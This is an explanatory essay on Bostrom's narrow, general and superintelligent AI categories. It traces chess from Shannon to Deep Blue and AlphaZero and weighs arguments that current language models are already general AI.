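# Narrow, general or superintelligent: where current AI products fall in Nick Bostrom's categories, and why the labels are disputed

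## Bostrom's narrow, general and superintelligent AI

People who write about artificial intelligence (AI) often sort it into three categories. Narrow AI performs well on one task or a small family of tasks. The usual example is a chess engine, which only chooses chess moves. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do most cognitive tasks about as well as a person, so the same system could keep a shop's accounts and plan a school timetable. Superintelligence would far outperform people at almost everything that takes thought. No agreed example exists, but a machine would qualify if it were far better at physics than any physicist, far better at negotiating than any diplomat, and similarly far ahead in nearly every other field.

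Writers usually cite Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, for this scheme. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) asked what would happen if machines surpassed people in general intelligence, and whether people could still control them. The book predates large language models like those behind ChatGPT and its rivals. Readers have since tried to place those products in his categories and have reached opposite conclusions. They disagree partly about what the products can do, but much of the disagreement comes from the definitions, which are looser than their reputation suggests.

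### The tests in the book

Bostrom tentatively defines a superintelligence as any intellect that far surpasses human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". Deep Fritz, a leading chess program of the 2000s, doesn't qualify because it is smart only at chess. Bostrom accepts narrower terms such as "engineering superintelligence" if they name the field, but he uses "superintelligence" alone to mean superhuman general intelligence.

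Yorick Wilks (2019), a computer scientist who lectured on the book at Gresham College in London, explained why the definition needs its clause about many domains. Computers have long outperformed people in narrow domains, from arithmetic to chess, so without the clause a pocket calculator would count as superintelligent.

Bostrom's test depends only on performance, not on how the machine works or whether it has conscious experience. So the complaint that a language model merely predicts the next word has no direct bearing on the test. A critic would have to point to something the model does badly because it works that way.

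Bostrom's wording also shifts. Thirty pages later he writes of intellects that far surpass the best minds now living "across many very general cognitive domains", and admits that this is "still quite vague" before splitting the idea into speed, collective and quality forms. Five years before the book, in a short essay also titled *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) set a stricter standard, requiring a general intelligence that beats the best human brains "in every significant cognitive domain". These differences matter for an uneven system, such as one that beats the best specialists at mathematics, programming and law but cannot reliably run a small business for a month. It would fail the 2009 definition if running a business is a significant domain. It would probably also fail under "virtually all domains", depending on how one counts domains. Under "many very general cognitive domains",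 one could reasonably argue that it passes.

Bostrom describes machines that match human general intelligence as having "common sense and an effective ability to learn, reason, and plan" across a wide range of natural and abstract domains. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) offers a separate test, which is whether a machine could do most jobs people do "at least as well as a typical human". The paper reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that asked four groups of experts when to expect such "human-level machine intelligence" and told them that their answers would go into Bostrom's book. The combined median estimate was a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. For superintelligence, the median estimate was a 10% chance within two years of human-level machine intelligence and a 75% chance within thirty. Bostrom thought a quick transition was more likely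 than those estimates implied.

The main advantage of the professions test over the description is that anyone can apply it by going through a list of jobs.

Bostrom separates systems with a narrow range of cognitive capability from those with more generally applicable problem-solving capacities. In 2014 he classed essentially all the software then in use as narrow AI, including spam filters, route-finders, speech recognition and Google's search engine, which he thought was arguably the greatest AI system yet built. Chess programs are also narrow. Experts once thought that grandmaster play required general intelligence, but a special-purpose algorithm turned out to be enough.

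Bostrom thought language was different from chess. He reported a common view that understanding language as well as a human adult is an "AI-complete" problem, about as hard as building a generally intelligent machine. Whoever solved it would in all likelihood have built general AI already or be very close to it. Someone who thinks today's models understand language that well can therefore cite Bostrom to argue that general AI is here or nearly here. Those who find that conclusion absurd can deny that the models understand language, or argue that language, like chess, turned out not to require general intelligence.

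### Where the words came from

Bostrom inherited most of this vocabulary. The idea of a machine beyond human level goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good, whom Bostrom quotes, wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Older AI researchers such as Nils Nilsson distinguished "weak AI", which gives people aids to thought, from "strong AI", which tries to mechanize human-level intelligence. Bostrom treats Nilsson's strong AI and artificial general intelligence as the same thing.

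The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security to describe machines that could replace human intelligence in industrial and military work. Hardly anyone adopted it. A few years afterwards, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, independently suggested the phrase to the researcher Ben Goertzel as a book title. The book came out in 2007, and many people date the term to that book. Benjamin Todd does so in his 2026 essay *Do we already have AGI?*, and explains that Goertzel meant to contrast the term with AI that can do only a small range of tasks. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil had brought the term "narrow AI" to a wide readership in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*.

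In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says the term "artificial general intelligence" arose from frustration. After IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, some researchers felt that their colleagues had become absorbed in single tasks and had lost sight of the original goal, a broadly capable machine. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers the term as "a pejorative" that split the field into people doing the real work and people wasting their time on games. Some of that supposedly wasted work later helped the field along. "Narrow" was therefore a criticism before it became a category, and it can still sound like one when applied to a product.

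The meaning of "general" has also changed, mostly by narrowing. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics and have a fight. Robots kept struggling with laundry and doorknobs, and Mitchell notes that common definitions of AGI then lost their connection with the physical world. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Bostrom's professions test predates some of that narrowing. It doesn't exempt machines from plumbing or nursing, though many people who now use the word AGI would.

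Todd recounts that Legg and Marcus Hutter also defined intelligence without reference to humans in 2007, as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Under this definition, intelligence is a matter of degree, and no point on the scale marks where "general" begins. Other writers added the human level as a threshold. Todd defends it as a natural place to draw a line but grants that any line is ultimately arbitrary.

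### How much of the ladder is Bostrom's

In the popular version of the scheme, AI starts narrow, becomes general, then becomes superintelligent. Bostrom also describes a sequence, comparing progress to a railway on which human-level machine intelligence is a stop called Humanville Station and superhuman intelligence is a short distance down the line. He expects the train to "swoosh right by" the station.

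Bostrom's own scale, though, has different stages. In the chapter on how fast the change might happen, he draws a curve of machine capability over time that crosses a "human baseline", then a "civilization baseline" (the combined intellectual capability of all humanity), and later reaches "strong superintelligence", which is vastly beyond both. Narrow AI is not a stage on this chart, and the best systems of 2014 are far below the human baseline. A machine that outdid every individual person at virtually everything might still fall well short of strong superintelligence, a distinction the three-stage scale doesn't make.

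Bostrom also treats human-level intelligence as a small range. In *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, a review of the book, Miles Brundage highlights an idea Bostrom took from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, that the distance between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the distance between Einstein and a superintelligence. On this view, a machine that is improving quickly would not stay at human level for long.

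Bostrom also does not assume that a machine must become AGI, in the sense of matching people across the board, before it can move toward superintelligence. He expected early AIs to have "very different profiles of cognitive strengths and weaknesses" from biological minds. He even describes an intelligence explosion, a rapid run of self-improvement, that begins with a system below human level in most respects but very good at coding and AI research.

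The progression from narrow to general to superintelligent AI owes much more to Tim Urban than to Bostrom. On 22 January 2015, Urban published the first half of a long essay on his blog, Wait But Why, inspired in large part by this debate. Urban (2015), in *The AI Revolution*, sorted AI into three "caliber" categories, in the words of a published summary: artificial narrow intelligence (ANI), artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial superintelligence (ASI). His section headings describe a world running on ANI, then a road from ANI to AGI, then a road from AGI to ASI. Bostrom does not use the abbreviations ANI and ASI in his own account of how machines would pass human level.

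Urban's definition of ASI, the top category, comes from a paper Bostrom wrote in the late 1990s. As quoted in Santa Cruz Works' *AI News*, it describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. Bostrom's book later replaced that wording with "virtually all domains of interest", so readers who met the idea through Urban learned a version that Bostrom had already revised. The change is small, although the book's short definition doesn't mention wisdom or social skills.

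Urban explained the scheme well, which probably helped it spread. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, he used the music service Pandora as his example of narrow AI: it can recommend a song, but "if you ask it for dating advice, it will look at you blankly". That example worked in the mid-2010s. Later explainers kept the scheme and still put all present-day software at its lowest level. SlashGear's *How Close Are We To AI Superintelligence?*, written after January 2025, classes everything from chatbots to self-driving cars as narrow. This is odd by Urban's own example, since a chatbot will give dating advice, whether or not the advice is good. The scheme has only one level below AGI, so it groups a system with wide range and uneven quality with a chess engine. Bostrom's distinction between narrow and more generally applicable capability does not require that grouping.

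### What "human-level" leaves open

Some of the researchers whose interviews Bostrom read refused to give dates for human-level AI because they thought the notion was ill-defined or misleading. They had a point, and Katja Grace (2014) explained why most clearly in *Superintelligence Reading Group*, her notes for an online group that read Bostrom's book week by week. She listed what the phrase "human-level AI" leaves unclear.

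Cost comes first on Grace's list. Matching a person at a job could mean doing it as well at any price, or doing it as well for what a person would cost. An AI accountant that cost a million dollars a month would be a scientific landmark but would put no accountants out of work. Grace also asks what to say if AI replaced almost everyone in the economy because it was so much cheaper, even though it often did the work worse. AI would then have transformed employment while still failing a strict test of quality.

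A definition of human-level AI must also specify which tasks count. They might be anything a person can earn money for, anything a person is good for, or only mental tasks, in which case Grace wonders whether daydreaming counts. A crude measure of jobs replaced would imply that farm machinery reached human level long ago, because almost everybody once worked in farming and hardly anybody in rich countries does now.

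It is also unclear which humans the machine has to match. Bostrom's professions test refers to "a typical human", which could mean a typical person or a typical member of the profession. A typical person cannot perform surgery, so matching one at surgery is trivial, but matching a typical surgeon is not. Todd argues for comparing the machine with the surgeon, because nobody hires randomly selected people for skilled work and so beating them is not very interesting. Bostrom is more careful about which tools the human has. His baseline is a representative adult with the information sources and technological aids of a developed country, fixed at the year 2014. The machine is therefore compared with someone who has a search engine and a spreadsheet, and the standard does not rise as people acquire AI tools.

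The last item most undermines the order of the categories, because machines do not improve at all human skills at the same rate. A machine's performance on each skill can be expressed as a ratio to a person's, with 1 meaning parity. If "human-level" means at least parity on every skill, a machine qualifies when its lowest ratio reaches 1. Unless all the ratios reach 1 together, the others are already higher by then, and some, such as arithmetic, have been far higher for decades. Grace concludes that the first machine to qualify would look "very super-human" rather than human-level. On this strict reading, AGI is barely a separate stage, because a system's worst skills may keep it "not yet general" until it is close to superintelligent.

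A looser standard would require only that a machine be competitive with a person overall, even if it is better at some tasks and worse at others. Grace finds this hard to define in a useful way, since some firms would already pay more for a microscope than for an employee, and nobody thinks the microscope is a superhuman intellect. She therefore keeps the stricter meaning but warns that what people predict of human-level AI may happen before any machine technically meets it. For example, a system that could do most office work but could not learn a card game from a child might change the labour market without meeting the definition.

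### Model, agent and product

Since 2014, it has also become unclear what exactly the label should apply to. A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers feed it an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjust the numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment. They then train it on worked examples, people's ratings of its answers and problems whose solutions a computer can check, until it can answer questions, reason at length and use tools. On its own, such a model takes in text or images and returns an output. It carries nothing over from one conversation to the next unless other software stores the information and feeds it back in.

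That other software turns the model into an agent by running it in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as searching the web or running code, the software performs it and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action. With stored notes for memory, the loop can run for hours or days. Engineers call this software a harness, or scaffolding, and it controls the model's input, memory and access to tools. The product a customer gets consists of one or more models, a harness, an interface, rules about what the system will refuse, and a price.

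People switch between labelling products and labelling models without noticing. Todd opens his essay with the growing number of people online who say that "Claude Code and GPT 5.3" are already AGI. Claude Code is a product, a coding agent that Anthropic builds around its own models, while GPT 5.3 is a model from OpenAI. The two could deserve different labels even if Anthropic's models were only as good as GPT 5.3, because a product can be far more capable than the model inside it. For example, a chatbot connected to a chess engine will play better than any human, but its language model may still play badly on its own.

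Bostrom's definitions suggest judging the whole system rather than the model alone. He writes of "any intellect" without specifying how it is built, and he counts a large collection of smaller intellects as a superintelligence if the collection performs well enough. The professions test also supports judging the whole system, because a bare model that answers one message at a time cannot hold down a job. Some enthusiasts say that models already have the raw intelligence for AGI and need only the right scaffolding. Todd doubts this because several of the gaps look to him like gaps in raw skill. He adds that good scaffolding is a large part of the problem, and that AGI will not exist until someone builds that scaffolding.

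## Chess as a test of intelligence, from 1950 to AlphaZero

For much of the twentieth century, many researchers expected that only a generally intelligent machine could play chess as well as the best people. They were wrong, and both sides of the argument over language models cite their mistake. Some say it proves that a machine can master an impressive task and still be narrow, while others say it proves that sceptics will discard any test as soon as a machine passes it.

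### Why researchers chose chess

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, admitted that the problem was perhaps of no practical importance, but he hoped a solution would act "as a wedge in attacking other problems". He had in mind machines that would route telephone calls, translate between languages, orchestrate a melody and make strategic decisions in simplified military operations.

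Chess suited this purpose, Shannon argued, because its rules state exactly which moves are legal and what counts as winning, and because it is difficult but not impossibly so. Its separate squares and turns also fit a digital computer. He added that people generally believed skilful chess requires thinking, so if a machine played well, they would have to either admit that machines might think or narrow what they meant by thinking.

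In 1958 Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw, who developed an early chess program, wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In the chapter *Rewards for Robots* and the one after it, Mitchell (2019) quotes that line alongside a later remark by Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind. Hassabis said that leading computer scientists believed for decades that a competent chess computer would "soon also surpass all other human abilities".

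This belief was reasonable at the time, because every known strong chess player was a person who could also learn other things, make plans and hold a conversation.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the most exact version of the prediction in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He guessed that no program that could only play chess would ever beat everyone at it. A program that could beat anyone would be generally intelligent, he thought, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. His guess was specific enough for events to refute it.

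Others made a more modest claim for chess. In the 1960s, the Soviet computer scientist Alexander Kronrod proposed it as the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is easy to breed and manipulate and because much of what they learn from it carries over to other species. By this comparison, chess did not have to be the core of intelligence to be useful to AI, because much of what researchers learned from it would carry over to other problems.

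John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence, thought the field had wasted the opportunity to learn from chess because programmers cared more about winning. HiLobrow's *Chess Match (11)* (2010) quotes his complaint that it was as if geneticists after 1910 "had organized fruit fly races" and focused on breeding flies that could win.

### The ten-year forecast

On 14 November 1957, Simon addressed the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh with a speech he and Newell had written together. In the printed version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), they predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. Over the same period, they expected computers to discover and prove an important new theorem and to write music that critics found aesthetically valuable. They also predicted that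 most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs "or of qualitative statements". The last phrase made the psychology prediction easy to fulfil, since many psychological theories were already qualitative.

Their confidence came from programs that used heuristics, or rules of thumb, on problems that had no known efficient exact method. One program they had written with Shaw found proofs of mathematical theorems. They had much less evidence for chess. Simon told the audience that one computer played "a pretty fair game of checkers" and that several others could handle the rudiments of chess. He nevertheless expected that "in a visible future" the range of problems machines could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". He was forecasting general AI from a handful of programs that each did one thing.

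The chess prediction came true about thirty years late. Conversable Economist's *1957* (2020), which reprints much of the address, points out that even then it took vastly more powerful computers. It concludes that the error of 1957 suggests the most expert and imaginative people in a field may be too excited by its progress to see the difficulties, though it doesn't show that later optimism about AI is baseless.

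Simon didn't regard the forecasts as an error. In 1998 the computer scientist William Rapaport wrote to ask him where he had published the chess prediction. In their exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology". He said he would make them again for the same reasons, and added in brackets, "Some people never seem to learn." The date he predicted is hard to defend, but he could fairly say that he had been right about the direction when others doubted that a machine would ever play at that level. The wider hope also failed, because the machine that eventually did so had no general ability.

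### How a program chooses a move

Shannon's paper already contained the basic method later used to beat the world champion. In principle, a computer could play perfectly by following every possible line to the end of the game. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about thirty legal moves, so a move by White and a reply by Black give roughly a thousand possibilities. A typical game has about forty of these pairs, or about 10¹²⁰ lines. A machine that checked a million lines a second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

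The program must therefore stop early and estimate who is ahead. Shannon's estimate, or evaluation function, gives each side 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It subtracts half a point for each weak pawn and adds a tenth of a point for each available move. The score is White's total minus Black's. Suppose White has an extra rook, Black has an extra knight, and White has two more weak pawns but ten more available moves. The score is 5 − 3 − 1 + 1 = 2, so White is ahead by about two pawns. Shannon said the half-point and tenth-point values were rough guesses.

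Minimax is the rule for choosing a move from such scores. In a simple example, White can play A or B, and Black has two possible replies to each. Higher scores are better for White.

| White's move | Score after Black's first reply | Score after Black's second reply | What White can count on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 9 | 2 |

White would like to reach the 9, but Black picks the reply, and after B a sensible opponent will pick the 2. After A, Black can do no better than hold White to 3. White should therefore play A. The program takes the minimum wherever Black chooses and the maximum wherever White chooses:

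max(min(3, 5), min(2, 9)) = max(3, 2) = 3

To look further ahead, the program builds a bigger tree and applies the same rule from the bottom upwards.

Alpha-beta pruning gives the same answer with less work. After examining both replies to A, the program has established that White can get at least 3. It then examines the first reply to B, which scores 2. Black can therefore hold White to 2 or less after B, whatever the other reply scores. B is already worse than A, so the program doesn't need to examine the reply that scores 9.

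Alpha and beta are limits that the program updates as it searches. Alpha is the score White can already guarantee, here 3, and beta is the score Black can already hold White to, here 2. The program abandons the branch once beta is no higher than alpha.

The number of positions this skips depends on the order of the search. The program would have had to look at all four positions if it had come to the 9 before the 2, or if it had started with B. In the best case, with *b* possible moves at each turn and an even number *d* of turns, the program examines only 2*b*^(*d*/2) − 1 final positions instead of *b*^*d*. That is three positions instead of four for the small tree, and 53,999 instead of 729 million for Shannon's thirty moves per turn and three moves by each side. Shannon estimated that a full search to that depth would take more than sixteen minutes a move at a million positions a second.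 At the same speed, alpha-beta with perfect ordering would take about a twentieth of a second.

Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* credits the idea to Newell and Simon, and lists McCarthy, Arthur Samuel of IBM and Alexander Brudno as independent inventors.

Minimax and alpha-beta work as well for checkers as for chess, because they need only a list of legal moves and a way to score positions. In a chess program that uses them, all the knowledge of chess is in the scoring.

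### Deep Blue

Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s combined these elements, and according to Mitchell, IBM's Deep Blue used much the same method forty years later. Deep Blue looked further ahead, scored positions in far more detail and ran on hardware IBM designed for chess. Hsu (1999) recalled in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that one of his original goals with Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, was to see what would happen if he made an existing kind of chess machine about a thousand times faster.

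The 1997 machine was an IBM supercomputer with thirty nodes, each carrying sixteen chess chips. The 480 chips provided most of the computing power. They examined an average of 200 million positions a second, compared with the one million a second that Shannon had called "very optimistic".

Besides its speed, Deep Blue had an evaluation function with more than 8,000 terms, compared with a handful in Shannon's formula. The designers tried to include every way of judging a position that they could find in chess books, and added terms to correct the known weaknesses of computer players. They also got help from the grandmaster Joel Benjamin after he beat a smaller version of the machine 2–0.

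Garry Kasparov, the world champion, beat an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996. IBM's team then redesigned the chip and its evaluation function for a six-game rematch in May 1997. Kasparov won the first game and Deep Blue won the second. They drew the next three, and Deep Blue won the last to take the match 3½–2½. A one-game difference is weak evidence that Deep Blue was the stronger player, but the question soon stopped mattering because chess programs kept improving. In *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning*, Kasparov (2018) wrote that a chess app on a phone could now be stronger than Deep Blue.

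Deep Blue could only play chess. Its chips contained circuits for generating chess moves and for scoring features such as pawn structure. Its only output was a chess move, which a member of the IBM team made on the board. Machine learning played no central part in the system, so nobody could have trained it to play bridge. The supercomputer that housed the chips could have run a payroll program, but the chess system would not have made that program any better.

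### Kurzweil's dilemma and Bostrom's two conclusions

Five years before the rematch, Ray Kurzweil (1992) reduced minimax to a single instruction in *A Formula for Intelligence*: pick your best move, assuming that your opponent will do the same. He argued that if an excellent player needs nothing more, then either the formula captures at least some forms of intelligence or chess is not an intelligent game.

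Kurzweil also made a much better forecast than Simon and Newell, who did not have the decades of results that he could extrapolate from. The difference between two chess players' ratings gives the expected score when they meet. The best computers of 1992 were rated about 2600 and were gaining 45 points a year, while the world champion was rated 2800. Kurzweil concluded that computers would overtake everyone in "a few years". At 45 points a year, they would close the gap in about four and a half years, or early in 1997.

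His dilemma is less convincing, because it treats the need for intelligence as a fixed property of the game. Whether chess takes intelligence depends on the player's other abilities. Shannon described an experiment by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who asked chess masters to think aloud while choosing a move. One master considered only 44 positions. A player who can examine so few needs judgement built up over years to choose them, while a machine that examines 200 million a second can manage with much cruder judgement. Kurzweil noticed this himself, writing that people play chess by recognising patterns from past games, which is a more powerful technique than the problem strictly requires.

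Deep Blue's designers and their grandmaster adviser built thousands of judgements about what makes a position good into its formula, so some of the intelligence in its play came from them.

One conclusion Bostrom drew from chess in the first chapter of *Superintelligence* is that strong play does not need general intelligence. People might have thought it required abstract concepts, flexible plans and perhaps a model of the opponent's mind.

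Bostrom also drew a less-noticed conclusion from chess. If a surprisingly simple algorithm could master the game, he suggested, an equally simple one might be enough for general reasoning or for a key part of programming, so general AI might be easier to build than it seems. He offered this as speculation, and chess is weak support for it. A chess program has complete information, fixed rules and an undisputed result to check its guesses against, all of which are missing when someone decides whether to close a factory.

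Bostrom also quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who was struck that AI could by then do "essentially everything that requires 'thinking'" but little of what people and animals do without thinking, such as recognising objects. Knuth overstated how much of this thinking AI could do, but his remark explains why chess misled people. They had ranked tasks by how hard they are for humans, which was a poor guide to how hard they would be for machines.

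### AlphaZero

In the same 1992 column, Kurzweil named Go as a game that search alone would not master, and suggested that neural networks trained on many examples might supply the judgement that search lacked. A Go player has about 250 possible moves at each turn, compared with about 35 in chess, and nobody had written a good evaluation function for Go. In 2014 Bostrom thought that Go programs might beat the human champion in about a decade if they kept improving at the same rate.

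In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. AlphaGo had learned partly from records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself, and won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee. DeepMind then applied the same approach to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) under the name AlphaZero.

AlphaZero begins with the rules of a game and a neural network with random weights. For any position, the network produces a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. Before choosing a move, the program explores several hundred continuations, giving more of them to moves that the network rates highly and to moves that have turned out well so far. This search produces a better ranking of the moves than the network does alone.

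Training uses that better ranking to correct the network. Suppose the network gives one move 60% and another 40%, but the search puts 25% of its effort into the first and 75% into the second. Training then shifts the network's probabilities towards the search's percentages. After the game, training also shifts the network's estimates of who would win towards the actual result. The corrected network guides the search in later games, which yields better corrections. Over millions of games, this turns a random player into an extremely strong one, without anyone telling the program that a queen is worth more than a knight.

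David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind published the main results in *Science* in 2018. In chess, AlphaZero played Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional engines, which used alpha-beta search and an evaluation function written by people. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew 839. Its score of about 57% corresponds to a lead of roughly 50 rating points, so it was clearly stronger, but not by a wide margin.

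An earlier 100-game match, which DeepMind reported in 2017, had looked more lopsided, with AlphaZero winning 28 games, drawing 72 and losing none. Critics objected that the time limit and memory settings had handicapped Stockfish, and DeepMind used more normal conditions for the longer match.

AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish. It compensated by choosing better lines to follow, which is closer to how de Groot's chess masters played. Learning to do this took a lot of computation. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after only four hours of training, but DeepMind used 5,000 specialised processors to generate the practice games.

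AlphaZero was broader than Deep Blue in that engineers supplied only the rules of a game and the program learned how to evaluate positions. Kurzweil had already pointed out that minimax could play a different game if a programmer replaced the module containing the rules. But someone still had to write an evaluation function for each new game, and nobody could write a good one for Go. Samuel had automated part of that work in the 1950s with a checkers program that adjusted the weights of its features by playing against itself, though he still chose the features.

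The trained programs were as narrow as ever. Mitchell notes that DeepMind used a different network and different built-in rules for each game. The chess network could not play Go, and nothing it had learned helped train the Go network. A single language model, by contrast, will attempt all three games, though it may play them badly. By Bostrom's standard, AlphaZero was three narrow systems produced by one fairly general method.

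AlphaZero's method needs a simulator that can run millions of games, using little computing power for each, and determine who won. Very few jobs have a simulator that good. Kasparov thought the approach might be repeated in any field "where virtual knowledge can be generated", but he also expected such systems to miss exceptions to their own rules, even in chess.

### The AI effect

The AI effect is the habit of no longer calling a task a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Pamela McCorduck wrote in *Machines Who Think*, her 1979 history of the field, that each time someone got a computer to do something new, such as playing good checkers, critics replied that it wasn't thinking. Hofstadter credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the rule that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Tesler later said that he had actually defined intelligence as whatever machines haven't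 done yet. McCarthy's version, which Bostrom quotes with sympathy, is "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore."

The complaint is serious, because no machine can ever qualify as intelligent if people take every task off the list as soon as a machine can do it. Saying that machines aren't intelligent would then convey nothing about them. Chess looks like a clear case. Mitchell points out that people took the second of the two options Shannon offered in 1950 and restricted their concept of thinking. She asks whether this came from a better understanding of intelligence or was another example of McCarthy's maxim, and leaves the question open.

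The record suggests that people stopped using chess as a test of general intelligence because they came to understand it better. The test rested on a prediction that a machine able to play like a champion would have other human abilities too. Deep Blue played like a champion and had no other abilities, so people were right to drop the test. Hofstadter had made a definite guess about chess and admitted that it was wrong. In 1996, after the earlier Deep Blue had taken a game from Kasparov, he told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He added that this didn't make Kasparov any less of a deep thinker, since a machine could play chess without thinking deeply, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings.

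Other reactions were evasions. Mitchell once heard a speaker say that Deep Blue may have beaten Kasparov but "didn't get any joy out of it", although nobody in the 1950s had proposed joy as part of the test. Saying that Deep Blue had never been AI was also an evasion, because chess had been a central problem in AI research for decades before the match. The label "narrow AI" is useful here as a way to credit Deep Blue with what it did without implying anything more.

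The two positions are compatible, and McCarthy held both. He complained that the field lost credit for whatever it got to work, but he didn't think Deep Blue's victory had taught anyone much about intelligence. In *AI as Sport*, McCarthy (1997) called the victory the culmination of a 22-year engineering effort and "a major sporting event".

Critics can always say after the event that a test measured something trivial, so they should support the claim with evidence. The critics of chess could identify the shortcut, a search of 200 million positions a second, and list ordinary things Deep Blue was unable to do. Anyone who dismisses a later achievement as "only another Deep Blue" should produce the same two kinds of evidence, because without them the comparison is just an analogy. Enthusiasts should likewise say which other abilities a success should bring with it, and then check whether the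 machine has them.

Many people stopped treating chess as a test of intelligence but kept the reasoning behind it. In July 1997, two months after the rematch, George Johnson wrote in the *New York Times* that a computer's victory over a human Go champion would be a sign that AI was "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing". One Go enthusiast told him that this might take a hundred years, but it took less than nineteen. Johnson came closer to being right than the chess forecasters had, because programmers had to build a system that learned to judge positions for itself, and DeepMind could reuse the method on other games. But the winning program could only play Go, so winning at Go, like winning at chess, did not require broader abilities.

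## The case that today's language models are already general

People who believe that general AI already exists start from the range of tasks a language model will attempt. Unlike Deep Blue or AlphaZero, it will try to write a sonnet, answer a tax question and play Go, along with many tasks its developers never thought of.

### Broad but weak

In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that ChatGPT and its rivals had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. They didn't think the models were especially good, and listed faults including invented citations and mistakes in simple arithmetic. They compared the models to ENIAC, a 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer, even though it was slow and unreliable by later standards.

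The essay listed five ways in which the models were general. They covered any topic that people write about online, did many kinds of task, handled images and sometimes sound as well as text, and worked in dozens of languages. They could also take on new tasks from instructions, and most of the argument rests on this fifth ability. A narrow system trained on several jobs can still do only those jobs, whereas a language model can pick up a new one from the prompt, without any change to the numbers inside its network. Researchers call this in-context learning. The essay's example is "equiantonyms", pairs of opposites with the same number of letters. A user can define the word, or just give a few pairs such as *love* and *hate*, and ask for more.

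Agüera y Arcas and Norvig concluded that these models performed competently at "pretty much any information task" that people can do, provided that someone can pose and answer it in ordinary language and measure the result. Those conditions exclude a lot of work, including much of nursing, which can't be done through language alone, and arguably managing a team, because the results can't be measured. "Competently" was also generous for 2023, and they admitted that the models were not qualified to be lawyers or doctors even though they could pass the exams.

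Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim is easier to defend if "general" refers only to breadth (the range of tasks a system can handle) and not to depth (how well it does them compared with people). A pocket calculator beats people at arithmetic but can do almost nothing else. The models of 2023 handled a wide range of tasks, most of them poorly compared with people. Bostrom's human-level category requires depth as well as breadth, so if Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were right, the models of 2023 were no longer narrow but had not reached human level.

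The comparison with ENIAC is weaker than it looks. Mathematicians can state exactly what makes a computer general-purpose, which is that it can carry out any calculation any other computer can, given enough time and memory. A slow computer is therefore as general as a fast one. Nobody has proved anything similar about language models and cognitive tasks, and a weak model won't eventually reach the right answer just because the user waits. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran wrote in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, that Alan Turing had a precise idea of universality for computation, but that it isn't clear he would have applied it to intelligence.

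### Why predicting words takes knowledge

A language model's basic training is in a single task, predicting the next word. Agüera y Arcas thinks this task is special because doing it well takes a good deal of knowledge about the world as well as grammar. He said so in an interview with Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026), in answer to the objection that a language model is as specialised as a chess engine, which is also trained in a single task.

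Suppose a training text reads "We left the ice cream on the dashboard all afternoon, and by evening it had melted." When the model predicts the last word, it receives a penalty of −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to "melted". A model that has learned only grammar might give each of twenty verbs that fit a probability of 1/20, for a penalty of 4.3. A model that has also learned what heat does to ice cream might give "melted" a probability of 80%, for a penalty of 0.3. Training adjusts the model to lower its average penalty over a wide variety of text, so it rewards knowledge of physics, tax law, gossip and anything else people write about.

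This explains why the knowledge is so varied, but not how much of it a given model has. Shortcuts also lower the penalty, and a subject that rarely comes up in the text has little effect on the average.

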